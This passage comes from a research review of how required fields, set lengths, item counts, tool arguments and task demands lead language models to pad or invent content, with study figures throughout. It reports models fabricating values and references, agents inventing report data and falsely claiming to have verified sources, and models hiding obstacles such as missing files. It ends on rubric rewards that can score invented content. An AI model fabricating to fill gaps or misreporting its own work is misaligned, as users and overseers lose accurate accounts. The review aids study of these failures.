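The second and third rows used identical prompts, so enforcement caused the 40-point difference between them. This is better evidence than *PhantomFill* offers for open models, because the starting rate was low enough for an increase to show. Such minimums are fairly common. Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% of 9,542 real schemas required at least one entry in some list of text or records.

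The last row seems to contradict Usman's finding that open models ignore escape values. However, Barali and Paudel's models were larger on average, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their prompt explicitly told the models to write "N/A" when information was unavailable. Model size probably matters. When Barali and Paudel demanded three or five entries from documents that held fewer, the two smallest models listed too many entries 90% and 83% of the time, despite the "N/A" option. In *PhantomFill*, the largest open model, Gemma 4 26B, was also the only one to use the escape value often, in 40% of trials.

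Across all eight models, those higher minimums raised the share of over-long lists from 34.5% to 55.4% when the schema stated them and to 90.1% when software enforced them. Allowing "N/A" under enforcement lowered the share to 51.0%, still above the original 34.5%.

Much of the added material was real text from the document, listed as the wrong kind of item. In one example, an email contained a single request and the schema asked for at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence of background, and "Thanks, Alan". Barali and Paudel estimate that about 80% of the extra entries under an enforced minimum were mislabeled text of this kind. Under a stated minimum the figure was 63%, and between 23% and 30% of the extra entries were invented. A model that must fill a slot therefore often mislabels real text if the document contains any it can copy. These errors are harder to catch than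 invented entries, because about half of the padding passes a check that each entry appears in the document.

Adding one line to the prompt, which told the model to list only what was available if there were fewer items than the minimum, removed the effect on average. It also made the models miss more real items (24.3%, compared with 17.0% when there was no minimum).

Letting Qwen3.5-9B reason before answering raised the share of over-long lists under a stated minimum from 43–47% to 81–83%. When it made an over-long list, its reasoning mentioned the shortage of items 88–89% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that the model padded its lists to meet the minimum rather than because it misread the document. However, the count of mentions comes from a search for set phrases, and nobody read the reasoning by hand.

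### How often models fill fields that should be blank

Benchmarks for ordinary extraction could show how often models invent entries outside such tests, but few report that rate separately. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and colleagues define invented and omitted values separately, then report a pass rate that combines every kind of error. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark is also called *ExtractBench*, say the characteristic failure on dense forms is inventing a value for a blank field, but their main accuracy score also combines this failure with other errors.

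*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on forms whose answers were in the source. For text sources, most models produced a valid form more than 95% of the time, but only 69% to 83% of the values matched the correct answer exactly. In one meeting transcript, a target age range of 15 to 35 became "25 to 35". The paper's conclusion that 17% to 31% of values were wrong despite a valid structure overstates the problem, because its score also gives zero to every value in an invalid form and treats "USA" as wrong when the expected answer is "United States". The benchmark measures missing fields separately but has no score for filling a field that should be blank.

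By contrast, in their test of three models on 115 meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The test was hard, with accuracy below 30% with or without enforcement. Still, it suggests that enforcement does little harm to accuracy when the answers are in the source.

Ferguson and colleagues found a different problem when they used the model providers' own enforcement features on much larger forms. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some schemas. They point out that a model working from a prompt can skip a difficult field or enter null, while strict enforcement may prevent this.

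*Demystifying Funding* (2026) reports errors on fields that should have been left blank. Its best system extracted details such as award sizes and durations from UK funding documents with 87.7% accuracy. It made 60 errors, which implies about 490 fields. In 47 of the 60, the model gave a value where the correct entry was null, while in only 4 it returned null when the document held an answer. The paper classes 30 of the 47 as hallucinations, meaning plausible values that the document did not contain, although it traces some of them to a metadata table. Other errors put a real value in the wrong field, such as the total funding in place of the maximum award. These figures are shares of errors, so they don't give the chance that a model will fill any particular blank, but they show that this system overfilled fields much more often than it left out answers.

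### Tool calls with missing arguments

Many AI systems let a model use tools, such as a database search or a booking service. To call a tool, the model fills in fields called arguments, such as a city and a date, and software acts on them. If a user asks for a flight without giving a date, the model has no answer for a required field. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in such systems, reports that models in a test called NoisyToolBench tended to make up plausible values for missing arguments instead of asking the user.

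An invented argument in a tool call can be harder to notice than an invented sentence. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked Qwen3-32B about defects at a factory's bonding station. The model invented an identifier for the station, and the database returned no records for it. The model then reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later test of 72 calls with free-text arguments, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers.

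The bonding station had an identifier, but the model didn't have it. A closed list of valid identifiers would have ruled out the invented one, although the model could still have picked the wrong station. Closed lists therefore help when they include the right answer. They caused trouble for GPT-5.5 because none of the permitted answers was right.

A wrong argument also does more damage than a blank one in some respects. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that errors in arguments cut task success by more than 12% in most cases, while choosing the wrong tool cut it by less than 8%. Models often tried another tool after choosing the wrong one, but after a wrong argument they usually accepted the result and continued. Larger models handled empty arguments much better than smaller ones did, but handled wrong values hardly any better.

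Some evaluations reward guessing when information is missing, and others penalise it. *UniACE* (2026) gives higher scores to a model that asks for the missing information, uses a reasonable default or explains what is missing, and lower scores to one that invents values or makes assumptions without saying so. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, tells models to fill a required field they can't read with the schema's default. If there is no default, the model should enter the first value on a closed list, or "#" in a text field. The "#" is easy to spot later, but in the finished form the first value on a list looks like a real answer.

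### What the vendors advise

Google Cloud's *Structured output* describes the risk most directly. It says that marking a field as required will "force the model to provide a value", and that a model without enough context will rely mainly on its training data. Fields are optional by default, and the guide recommends nullable fields, which accept null as an entry, to reduce hallucinations. In its example, a model turns a written weather forecast into a table. The forecast gives no wind speed for Tuesday, and the sample output has null there.

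OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that sticking to the schema "can result in hallucinations" if the input is completely unrelated to it. The problem also arose in *PhantomFill*, where the posts were closely related to the questions and only lacked the replies. OpenAI's feature also makes every field required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow null explicitly. The guide's opening example, which extracts the name, date and participants of an event, does not allow null. A developer who copied it for emails that sometimes omit the date would have built a form much like Usman's.

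Anthropic's *Define tools* says Haiku models "may infer missing parameters" and recommends Opus 4.8 for ambiguous requests because it asks for clarification when needed. But Haiku 4.5 was the model that refused Usman's required form every time, which is another sign that a model's behaviour on one kind of form doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another.

Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* covers cases where Claude invents parameters that aren't in the schema or uses values outside a closed list. Its suggested fixes include shorter lists and strict mode, which enforces the schema. These fixes ensure that an argument is permitted, but they don't check whether it is true. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* similarly lists missing required fields among the errors its feature prevents, but for some requests a missing field may be the only sign that the model had no answer.

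### What an honest refusal costs

In *PhantomFill*, GPT-5.5 with an escape value was the only combination that produced no fabricated entries and no format errors. Haiku's refusals kept false data out, but software that expects JSON would treat each one as a crash.

The reply Opus designed for the support tickets is a better compromise. The software still has to handle an unexpected set of fields, but it can read the status and pass the ticket to a person. Usman suggests that developers train models to refuse in this form. OpenAI already returns refusals in a separate field that software can detect, but its guide describes this field for requests the model declines on safety grounds, not for missing evidence.

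How software handles a rejected reply also matters. Software that validates forms often sends the reply back to the model with the error message and asks again. Barali and Paudel did this once for every list that fell short of a stated minimum. For Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% of these lists were over-long before the retry and 69.0% after it. For Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. Many of the first replies had been short because the document contained nothing more to list. An automatic retry might similarly undo a refusal like Haiku's, though neither study tested that.

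## Do longer and fuller answers contain more invented detail?

A request for prose has no required fields, but a set length or number of items can still require more than the model knows. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus. They varied only the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words.

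A program split each answer into single facts and looked for support on Wikipedia, then in the results of a Google search. If neither supported a fact, the program counted it as an error. Three people also checked 786 facts, and the program's result matched the majority's judgment for 89% of them.

For biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The longer answers therefore had a higher share of false statements, as well as more of them in total. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many errors as a 100-word one. It would contain five times as many if precision had stayed the same, so the extra statements and the drop in precision each account for roughly half of the additional errors.

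### Why precision falls

A model that has written something false might make further errors by building on it. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this. The fact right after an error was slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but facts further on were not. They also planted false details in the first sentence of each biography, for example changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let GPT-4o write the rest. The text after the false opening was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original one. At least in the Harrison Ford example, this is a mild test, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, and a false profession might lead to more errors.

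A model might also lose accuracy because it has more of its own text to keep track of. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths and then add 200 words on the person's career. They scored only the career section. It was 92.5% accurate after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. The result might differ for a report of many thousands of words.

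The remaining explanation is that the model uses its most reliable facts first, then runs out and turns to less reliable ones. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split evenly between two parts. The split answers were more accurate for every pair of topics, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 88.3% when split and 86.0% when not. Total length was the same, so the drop came from having to write more about one topic.

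This evidence is still indirect, because nobody can list the facts GPT-4o has learned. Obscure facts are also harder to find online, so some statements counted as errors in longer answers may be true facts that the program could not confirm. One of the paper's examples also fits the explanation poorly. In a 100-word biography, GPT-4o dated an Indian judge's time as chief justice from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it dated the appointment to 2009, which the paper marks as an error. GPT-4o seems to have learned the correct date but still gave the wrong one in the longer version.

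*From Loops to Oops* (2024) describes a more direct test. According to Barali and Paudel, the researchers asked models for 25 facts where at most 10 existed. The lists moved from correct facts to invented ones and then to repetitions. Within Pythia, a family of research models, the larger versions gave more correct facts but also invented more and repeated themselves less, so their padding was harder to spot.

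### When less is left to describe

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tried to separate length from the demand to add more. They used three models that describe images and 500 photographs. Objects that are not in the picture tend to appear towards the end of such descriptions. They recorded each object's position as a fraction of the description's length, so an object mentioned halfway through scored 0.5.

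Zheng and colleagues then reduced how much the model had left to describe. In one version, they cropped each photograph to about a third of its area. In another, they put two sentences describing the picture into the prompt and asked for other details. The invented objects appeared earlier in both cases, and adding more sentences of description moved them earlier still. They conclude that a model first names what it recognises, then fills out the description with things that would plausibly be there.

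That would be the visual equivalent of running out of facts, but the measure is weak. Dividing by length adjusts for length but doesn't hold it fixed, and an object's position doesn't show how many objects the model invented. If a model skipped the real objects that the prompt had already covered, the invented ones would appear earlier even if their number stayed the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show an increase in either the number or the share of false statements.

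Zheng and colleagues also used five different prompts to get descriptions of each photograph. Only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects involved an object that appeared in just one answer. The rest involved objects that recurred across answers, which suggests that something in the picture led the model to mention them. Some may have been real things that the model misidentified, which would make them honest errors.

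*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) gives error rates for a similar situation in text. In the study, models edited doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original reply was under 200 characters, the edited version contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, depending on the model. When the original was over 600 characters, the number of facts stayed about the same. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision was 12 to 23 points lower on the short replies than on the long ones. Mistral's was 65% on short replies and 88% on long ones.

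Here the shorter texts had the higher false share, the opposite of what length alone would produce. The paper attributes this to models treating a brief reply as incomplete. The short and long replies covered different topics, so other differences may have contributed. Gemini also added facts to the short replies, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95% throughout, so adding detail does not have to mean inventing it.

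### Asking for more items

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), nine open-weight models listed academic references from memory on 50 computer science topics. Each model had to give 5, 10 or 15 references per topic. Averaging the nine models' results gives the following picture for titles:

| References requested | Share of titles wrong | Range across models | Right titles per list | Wrong titles per list |
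|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 43–78% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 64% | 57–87% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 70% | 60–89% | 4.5 | 10.5 |

Asking for 15 references instead of 5 doubled the number of real titles and almost quadrupled the number of false ones. The share of false titles rose for every model.

The error rate jumped after the second reference and then levelled off. This looks like one or two famous papers per topic followed by guesswork, rather than a gradual decline. Longer lists have higher error rates largely because the first two references make up a smaller share of them. All nine models were fairly small, and a larger model could probably cite more real papers before guessing.

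Asking for more items can make answers worse even when the number is reasonable. In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 21 patient profiles and asked for the relevant side effects, first with no set number and then with a target of 20 to 30. They chose that range because the doctors' reference lists usually contained that many. In a separate test, the models picked side effects from a list that doctors had vetted. The table shows how the target changed the results for three models.

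| Model | Precision, from memory | Recall, from memory | Precision, from vetted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.58 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.92 → 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.28 | 0.90 → 0.89 |

Assuming a typical reference list of 25 side effects, GPT-5.3 went from listing about 19 items to about 25 without getting any more right. Gemma went from about 8 items to about 24 and gained less than one correct item. Precision fell for all seven models, so here too the share of false items rose. Some of the "false" items may be real side effects that the doctors left out, though that can hardly explain such a large drop in Gemma's precision.

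The target did little harm to most models when they had enough good material to meet it. Given the vetted list, six of the seven models lost at most 11 points of precision when the target was added. The seventh, Qwen 2.5 7B, selected too much, and its precision fell from 63% to 22%.

Barali and Paudel found much the same with documents. Their schema minimums did not lengthen lists when the document already contained enough items. When it contained too few, the wording of a prose request also mattered. Asking for "up to" a certain number raised the share of over-long lists from 34.5% to 42.7%, even though it permits a shorter list, and asking for "exactly" a certain number raised it to 50.9%. The average list became shorter in both cases because the models also cut lists that had been far too long, so average length can hide padding.

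In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, models typically scored only one to three points lower on questions with four to eight correct items than on questions with three. This shows that a somewhat longer list is only slightly harder to get right. But each question calls for no more items than there are correct ones, so the result is little evidence about padding or against the findings above.

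### References that must meet a condition

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) kept the list length fixed and made the items harder to supply. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to name ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, though most of the famous papers in these areas appeared at conferences. The prompt required every citation field, including volume and page numbers, and allowed no explanation. GPT-5.2 answered with reasoning on and off, and Gemini answered with reasoning on and at its minimum setting.

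Students then looked up every reference. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the three kinds of failure, assuming they do not overlap.

| Share of 250 references | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
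| No such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these failures | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

Without reasoning, the models mostly broke the condition and named real conference papers. With reasoning, they broke it far less often but altered or invented more references. In one case, a model attributed a real NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal and made up the volume and page numbers. A reader who searches only for the title won't notice the false details.

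Niimi concludes that reasoning trades honest violations for distortions that are harder to detect. The last row suggests a more favourable reading. For GPT-5.2, violations fell by 62 points while alterations and inventions together rose by only 9. Most of the conference papers gave way to references that met the condition. The increase in GPT-5.2's invented papers, from 20 to 27, could also be chance. (The paper gives the first figure as 8.8% in one table, but 20 out of 250 is 8.0%.)

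Gemini's results support the warning better. Its invented papers doubled from 15 to 30, and its fully accurate references, counting conference papers, fell from 158 to 123.

Every list had ten items, so length can't explain these differences, and a list with more false references also has a higher share of them. But every prompt included the journal condition and the required fields. The study didn't test a version without them, so it can't show how many of the inventions they caused. Barali and Paudel found that reasoning increased padding in Qwen3.5-9B, which is consistent with Gemini's results.

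Models rarely return a short list when they run out of references. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), 38 models were asked for ten references on each of 24 topics, with no commentary. They supplied 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested and refused outright on only one of the 912 lists. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), prompts asked for complete bibliographic fields, and fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Only two of the models ever declined. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest fabrication rate but answered only about half the time, which implies that it fabricated about a fifth of the references it did give.

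### Are hard topics to blame?

A hard topic could make a model both ramble and make mistakes. Longer answers would then contain more errors even if asking for a longer answer didn't cause any. Studies that only compare the lengths of right and wrong answers can't rule this out.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), two small open-weight models answered short factual questions, and their wrong answers tended to be longer than their right ones. In a pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer would be longer 67% to 69% of the time. The paper did not adjust for question difficulty, and it counted refusals as wrong.

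*HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, shows that the link between length and hallucination can depend on the type of question. By the same measure, length identified the answer with a hallucination 78% of the time across all questions, but only 45% of the time among targeted questions, slightly worse than chance. The paper attributes this to the answers to targeted questions all being short. Even so, part of the overall link must come from open-ended questions producing both longer answers and more errors.

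Some correlations between length and hallucination look dramatic only because they count answers with at least one hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that 27% of one model's shortest answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of its longest. A constant error rate per statement would produce that gap if the longest answers were six times as long as the shortest, so the figures show that longer answers contain more false statements, but not that a higher share of their statements is false.

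Adjusting for length afterwards can reverse a comparison. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared prompts for concise and verbose answers, with 50 answers of each kind. The concise answers were more faithful to the supplied documents, but after a statistical adjustment for length, the verbose answers scored higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.71. This suggests that the concise prompt helped by shortening the answers rather than by improving the model's use of the documents. But a user who asks for a verbose answer also gets the extra length, so the unadjusted comparison is closer to what that user would experience.

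Hard topics can't explain why precision fell in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Seah and colleagues, because these experiments used the same people, topics or patients at every length and changed only the request.

Topic often affects accuracy more than the size of the request does. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Chen and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-32B got anywhere from almost none to more than 90% of its titles right, depending on the topic. Asking it for 15 references instead of 5 lowered the average share of correct titles by less than six percentage points.

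## How often do reports, clinical notes and code hide a gap with invented material?

Readers expect a research report to contain findings and an answer to a programming request to contain code, so these tasks put pressure on a model even when nobody sets a length or a required field. Most of the evidence is observational, because researchers have usually collected finished work and counted its errors. They have found that models fill gaps with invented material, but they rarely gave the same task without the pressure, so it is seldom clear how much of the invention the pressure caused.

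### Research reports

Deep research agents are language model systems that search the web over many steps and then write a long report. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, sorted the failures in about 1,000 such reports into 14 types. The most common, at 18.95% of all failures, was "strategic content fabrication", which they define as producing plausible but unfounded methods, data or case stories that "mimic scholarly rigor to create a false impression of credibility".

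Zhang and colleagues give an example from Kimi K2, an open-weight model. The task was a 1,500-word comparison of the investors Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, with "authoritative empirical data support". Kimi K2 wrote that Duan's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023, although Duan invests privately and such figures are generally not public. It also claimed that Duan built a $60 million stake in Apple within six weeks, and gave a precise rule that Munger supposedly used to limit borrowing. Zhang and colleagues call the return "likely fabricated" and the other details nearly impossible to verify. This wording is more cautious than the name of the category, which also implies an intention that nobody can infer from a finished report.

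Language models did much of the work of classifying the failures. A model first wrote an account of what had gone wrong in each agent's run, and five models from different companies then used these accounts to propose labels. After the researchers merged similar labels, three human experts tested them on samples of 24 to 54 runs and refined them into the final 14 types. In a later check on two agents, human experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an agreement score of about 0.9 for failures in the writing stage, the group that includes fabrication, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper gives no separate figure for fabrication.

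A sample account in the paper shows how this method can go wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro labels two things in an agent's work as invented: an official plugin called Bases for the note-taking program Obsidian, and "future events" dated July 2025. Obsidian did release a plugin called Bases in 2025, and July 2025 had passed by the time the paper came out. The mistake seems to come from Gemini's outdated knowledge. The account also attributes the supposed invention to the prompt's demand for depth, so such accounts are poor evidence about causes.

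The 18.95% is a share of the failures the coders recorded, so it doesn't measure how many reports contained invented material. The paper's scores allow a rough estimate because they are calculated from the number of failures per 100 tasks with a cosine formula. Reversing the formula gives between 69 and 94 writing-stage failures per 100 tasks for every agent except Gemini's, which had 29, but Gemini's published average doesn't match its individual scores. Fabrication makes up about half of the writing-stage failures overall, which suggests about 40 cases per 100 reports.

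The coders also put some cases of invention in other categories. Perplexity's agent had to write a statistical review of 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors but could not reach the databases it needed. It kept to its plan of 11 chapters and filled them with invented material, which the coders classed as a planning failure. Another agent cited database entries that did not exist and claimed to have cross-checked every reference, which the coders classed as a verification failure.

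Agents also padded reports with real material, though the coders recorded this much less often (2.51% of failures). In a report on AI in schools that had to be at least 10,000 words long, one agent repeated the same UNESCO and OECD guidance in three chapters. Barali and Paudel found similar padding in lists, where models mostly reused real text from the document.

### Did the prompts cause it?

Some of the tasks required things the agents could not honestly supply. One called for a research paper of at least 6,000 words on misinformation, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 references. An agent could review published studies for this, but it could not run a study and report the results. Another task required interviews with five to eight industry experts.

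The tasks began as shorter prompts in an older test called DeepResearch Bench. The investor task, for instance, originally asked only what the three men's investment philosophies were. Experts then added requirements for length, scope and format. Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions and found that most agents' citations supported their statements less often under the longer prompts.

This is the study's closest comparison with less pressure, and it suggests that the prompts are a cause. But the longer prompts also made the research harder, and the comparison doesn't measure fabrication directly, because a citation can fail to support a true statement.

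Zhang and colleagues also found that fabrication tended to occur when agents gathered too little outside information, as one would expect if they invent material to fill gaps in their evidence. Fabrication was less associated with long, disorganised reports, so a reader can't spot it by looking for padding.

### Later counts of the same problem

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two agent frameworks on 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and used GPT-5 to check the reports for three kinds of failure. They counted affected reports rather than individual failures, and a report could have more than one kind. One kind, which they call "synthesis hallucination", occurs when an agent lacks evidence and fills the gap with poorly supported content.

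| Reports affected, out of 100 | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly supported content | 25 | 80 |
| Drift from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that Step Deep Research fabricates data to meet structural requirements when it can't find enough facts. But both frameworks had the same tasks, so the requirements can't explain why one fabricated so much more often. The difference must come from the framework, the underlying model or the judging. As the judge, GPT-5 may have been more lenient towards reports it had written.

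Also, some of the 80 reports may not contain fabrications as defined earlier. A model can add a fact that it reliably learned in training but never looked up, and the judge could count that as poorly supported.

Even so, the two profiles suggest a trade-off between following instructions and avoiding fabrication. Open Deep Research often departed from its instructions, while Step Deep Research mostly followed them but made up information it lacked. Niimi found a similar pattern in reference lists, where models that obeyed the journal condition more often also altered or invented more references.

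### Agents that leave things out or stop to ask

Agents also fail by doing too little. Yu and colleagues tested two models on shorter questions that required several searches. In one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence 75 times, compared with once for MiroThinker-30B. GPT-5-mini answered 41% correctly and MiroThinker 73%. When an agent stopped early, it still gave an answer instead of abstaining.

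*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 203 research tasks from everyday life and work, each with about 20 scoring criteria. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, met 63.4% of the criteria by weight and scored below 50% on 41 tasks. The paper also found that a fluent summary could cover the broad topic but leave out names, figures, dates or sources the user had requested.

The agents GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked the user a question instead of starting the research. Nobody was there to reply during the test, so the run could end without a report. Wang and colleagues class this as a failure, which makes sense for an agent that has to work alone. When a user is present, a question may be the best response to an unclear request, and *UniACE* scores it that way for tool calls.

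*LIFESEARCH* gives no rates for omissions or questions and no separate count of invented statements. An agent can miss a criterion because it left something out, got it wrong or used figures from after the requested period. The 36.6% of criteria left unmet therefore can't be compared with the fabrication rates above, or used to tell whether newer agents invent less because they omit more.

### Clinical notes

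An AI scribe is software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. Many notes have a standard heading for the physical examination. A doctor may listen to a patient's chest without saying anything about it aloud, so the recording contains no lung finding to put under that heading. If the scribe writes "lungs clear" anyway, it has fabricated the finding. If the doctor never examined the chest, the scribe has fabricated the examination too.

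None of the error analyses above includes clinical notes, and their rates can't be applied to scribes because a scribe works from a single recording, while a research agent can search for what it lacks. The closest evidence is in *From Generation to Collaboration*, where most models were less accurate when expanding doctors' short replies to patients than when editing long ones. Unlike a scribe, though, those models had no examination section to complete.

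A direct test would give a scribe the same consultations with two templates, one with an examination heading and one without. It would also need to count invented and omitted findings separately, because a scribe can invent less simply by writing less, and a combined error count could hide that. The two errors also require different checks, since a doctor can see an invented finding in the note but has to remember an omitted one.

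### Code for things that cannot exist

A programming request can also have no honest solution. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 270 such requests to 17 open-weight models. Some named software packages that nobody had published. Others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory, however many items there are. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels for 94% of a sample of 138.

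| Response | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Invented solution, presented as correct | 36% |
| Refusal | 31% |
| Sound answer without a refusal, such as correcting a misspelled name | 15% |
| Warning, followed by the invented solution anyway | 10% |
| Solution to a different task | 7% |
| Broken or missing output | 1% |

Dasu and colleagues count every response except refusals and sound answers as a hallucination, which comes to 54%. The 36% in the first row is closer to the rate of fabrication, because the gap isn't hidden when a response includes a warning that a package may not exist. The split between types is less certain than the total, because the judge and the human labelers agreed on the type for only 67% of the responses they both labeled as hallucinations.

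One request was for help with a JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models failed the same request. An attacker can publish malicious code under the package's name, and a developer who runs the command will then install it. In another case, gpt-oss 120B supported a false claim about processors with an invented quotation from an Intel manual.

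#### What the comparisons isolate

Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 solvable requests by slightly changing the impossible ones, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one. Models hallucinated in 5% of their responses to these and wrongly refused only one out of 1,547. This is good evidence that most of the inventions happened because the request had no solution. But because both versions asked for code in the same way, the comparison doesn't show how much the demand for code contributed.

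The wording of the requests gives some indication. Each request came in one of ten styles, and the hallucination rate differed between them:

| Style of request | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Part of modernising a service | 63% |
| A manager's request | 56% |
| Work on a deadline | 52% |
| Quick question | 44% |
| Question from a learner | 43% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 21 percentage points, but could plausibly be from 8 to 34. The rows for deadlines and managers are in the middle, so urgency doesn't seem to be the main factor. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models invent more when a task sounds like routine work that someone has already approved. Each request appeared in only one style, so the differences between rows could partly come from the requests themselves. The order of the rows stayed the same after an adjustment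 for the type of request, but writing every request in every style would be a firmer test.

Models did much better when a request looked wrong. They failed 14% of the requests with a misspelled real package name, compared with 94% of those with a plausible but nonexistent JavaScript package. The hallucination rate on requests with impossible mathematics or contradictory requirements fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Many textbooks state the theorems that help a model recognise impossible mathematics, but few texts mention that a particular package does not exist.

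An automated check of package names against a public registry would catch many of the inventions. Dasu and colleagues estimate that 47% of the hallucinated responses would fail at installation, import or compilation, and that another 43% would run normally and be wrong only in their comments, names or explanations. A registry check would miss, for example, working code that a model had labelled with the name of a fictional algorithm.

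MiniMax-M3 hallucinated least, on 23% of the impossible requests. It also reached its output limit before answering 28 of the 361 requests, 8 of which were solvable. With a limit eight times higher, it finished 23 of the 28.

### Silence about an obstacle

A model can hide a gap without inventing anything, either by quietly solving a different task or by leaving a problem out of its account of the work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), those two models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

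If an agent has to summarise five files and one is missing, making up the missing file's contents is fabrication. If it summarises the other four and does not mention the fifth, every sentence in the summary may be true. The omission misleads the reader about how complete the work is, but checking each statement against its source would not reveal it. Someone would have to compare the summary with the original request. If the agent says it has read all five files, it has made a false statement about its own work.

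The two problems may also need different remedies. OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the unreported obstacles. This suggests the models can often recognise an obstacle and report it when told to. A similar instruction often failed in Usman's required forms, but a coding agent's final message is free text, where it can mention the missing file.

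## Does training on completeness checklists make answers less true?

Developers can also build the demand for completeness into a model's training, by using a rubric as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual method. For each criterion, the grader gives a verdict of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. For a rubric of m criteria, with weights w and verdicts s, the reward is:

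(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this importance-weighted coverage "rubric recall". Its denominator depends only on the checklist, whereas precision divides by the number of statements in the answer, so every false statement lowers precision.

Suppose a rubric for the history of the footbridge gives equal weight to five criteria: the designer, the opening date, the cost, the length and the residents' reaction. An accurate history that leaves out only the reaction scores 0.8. If the model adds invented remarks by the mayor, the score is still 0.8. If it also invents a reaction and the grader accepts it, the score rises to 1. An extra sentence can lower the score only if it makes the answer fail a criterion it had met, or if the rubric has a criterion that penalizes such sentences. How well this reward protects accuracy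 therefore depends on how many criteria penalize them and how much weight those criteria carry.

### Higher marks with the rubric, lower marks without it

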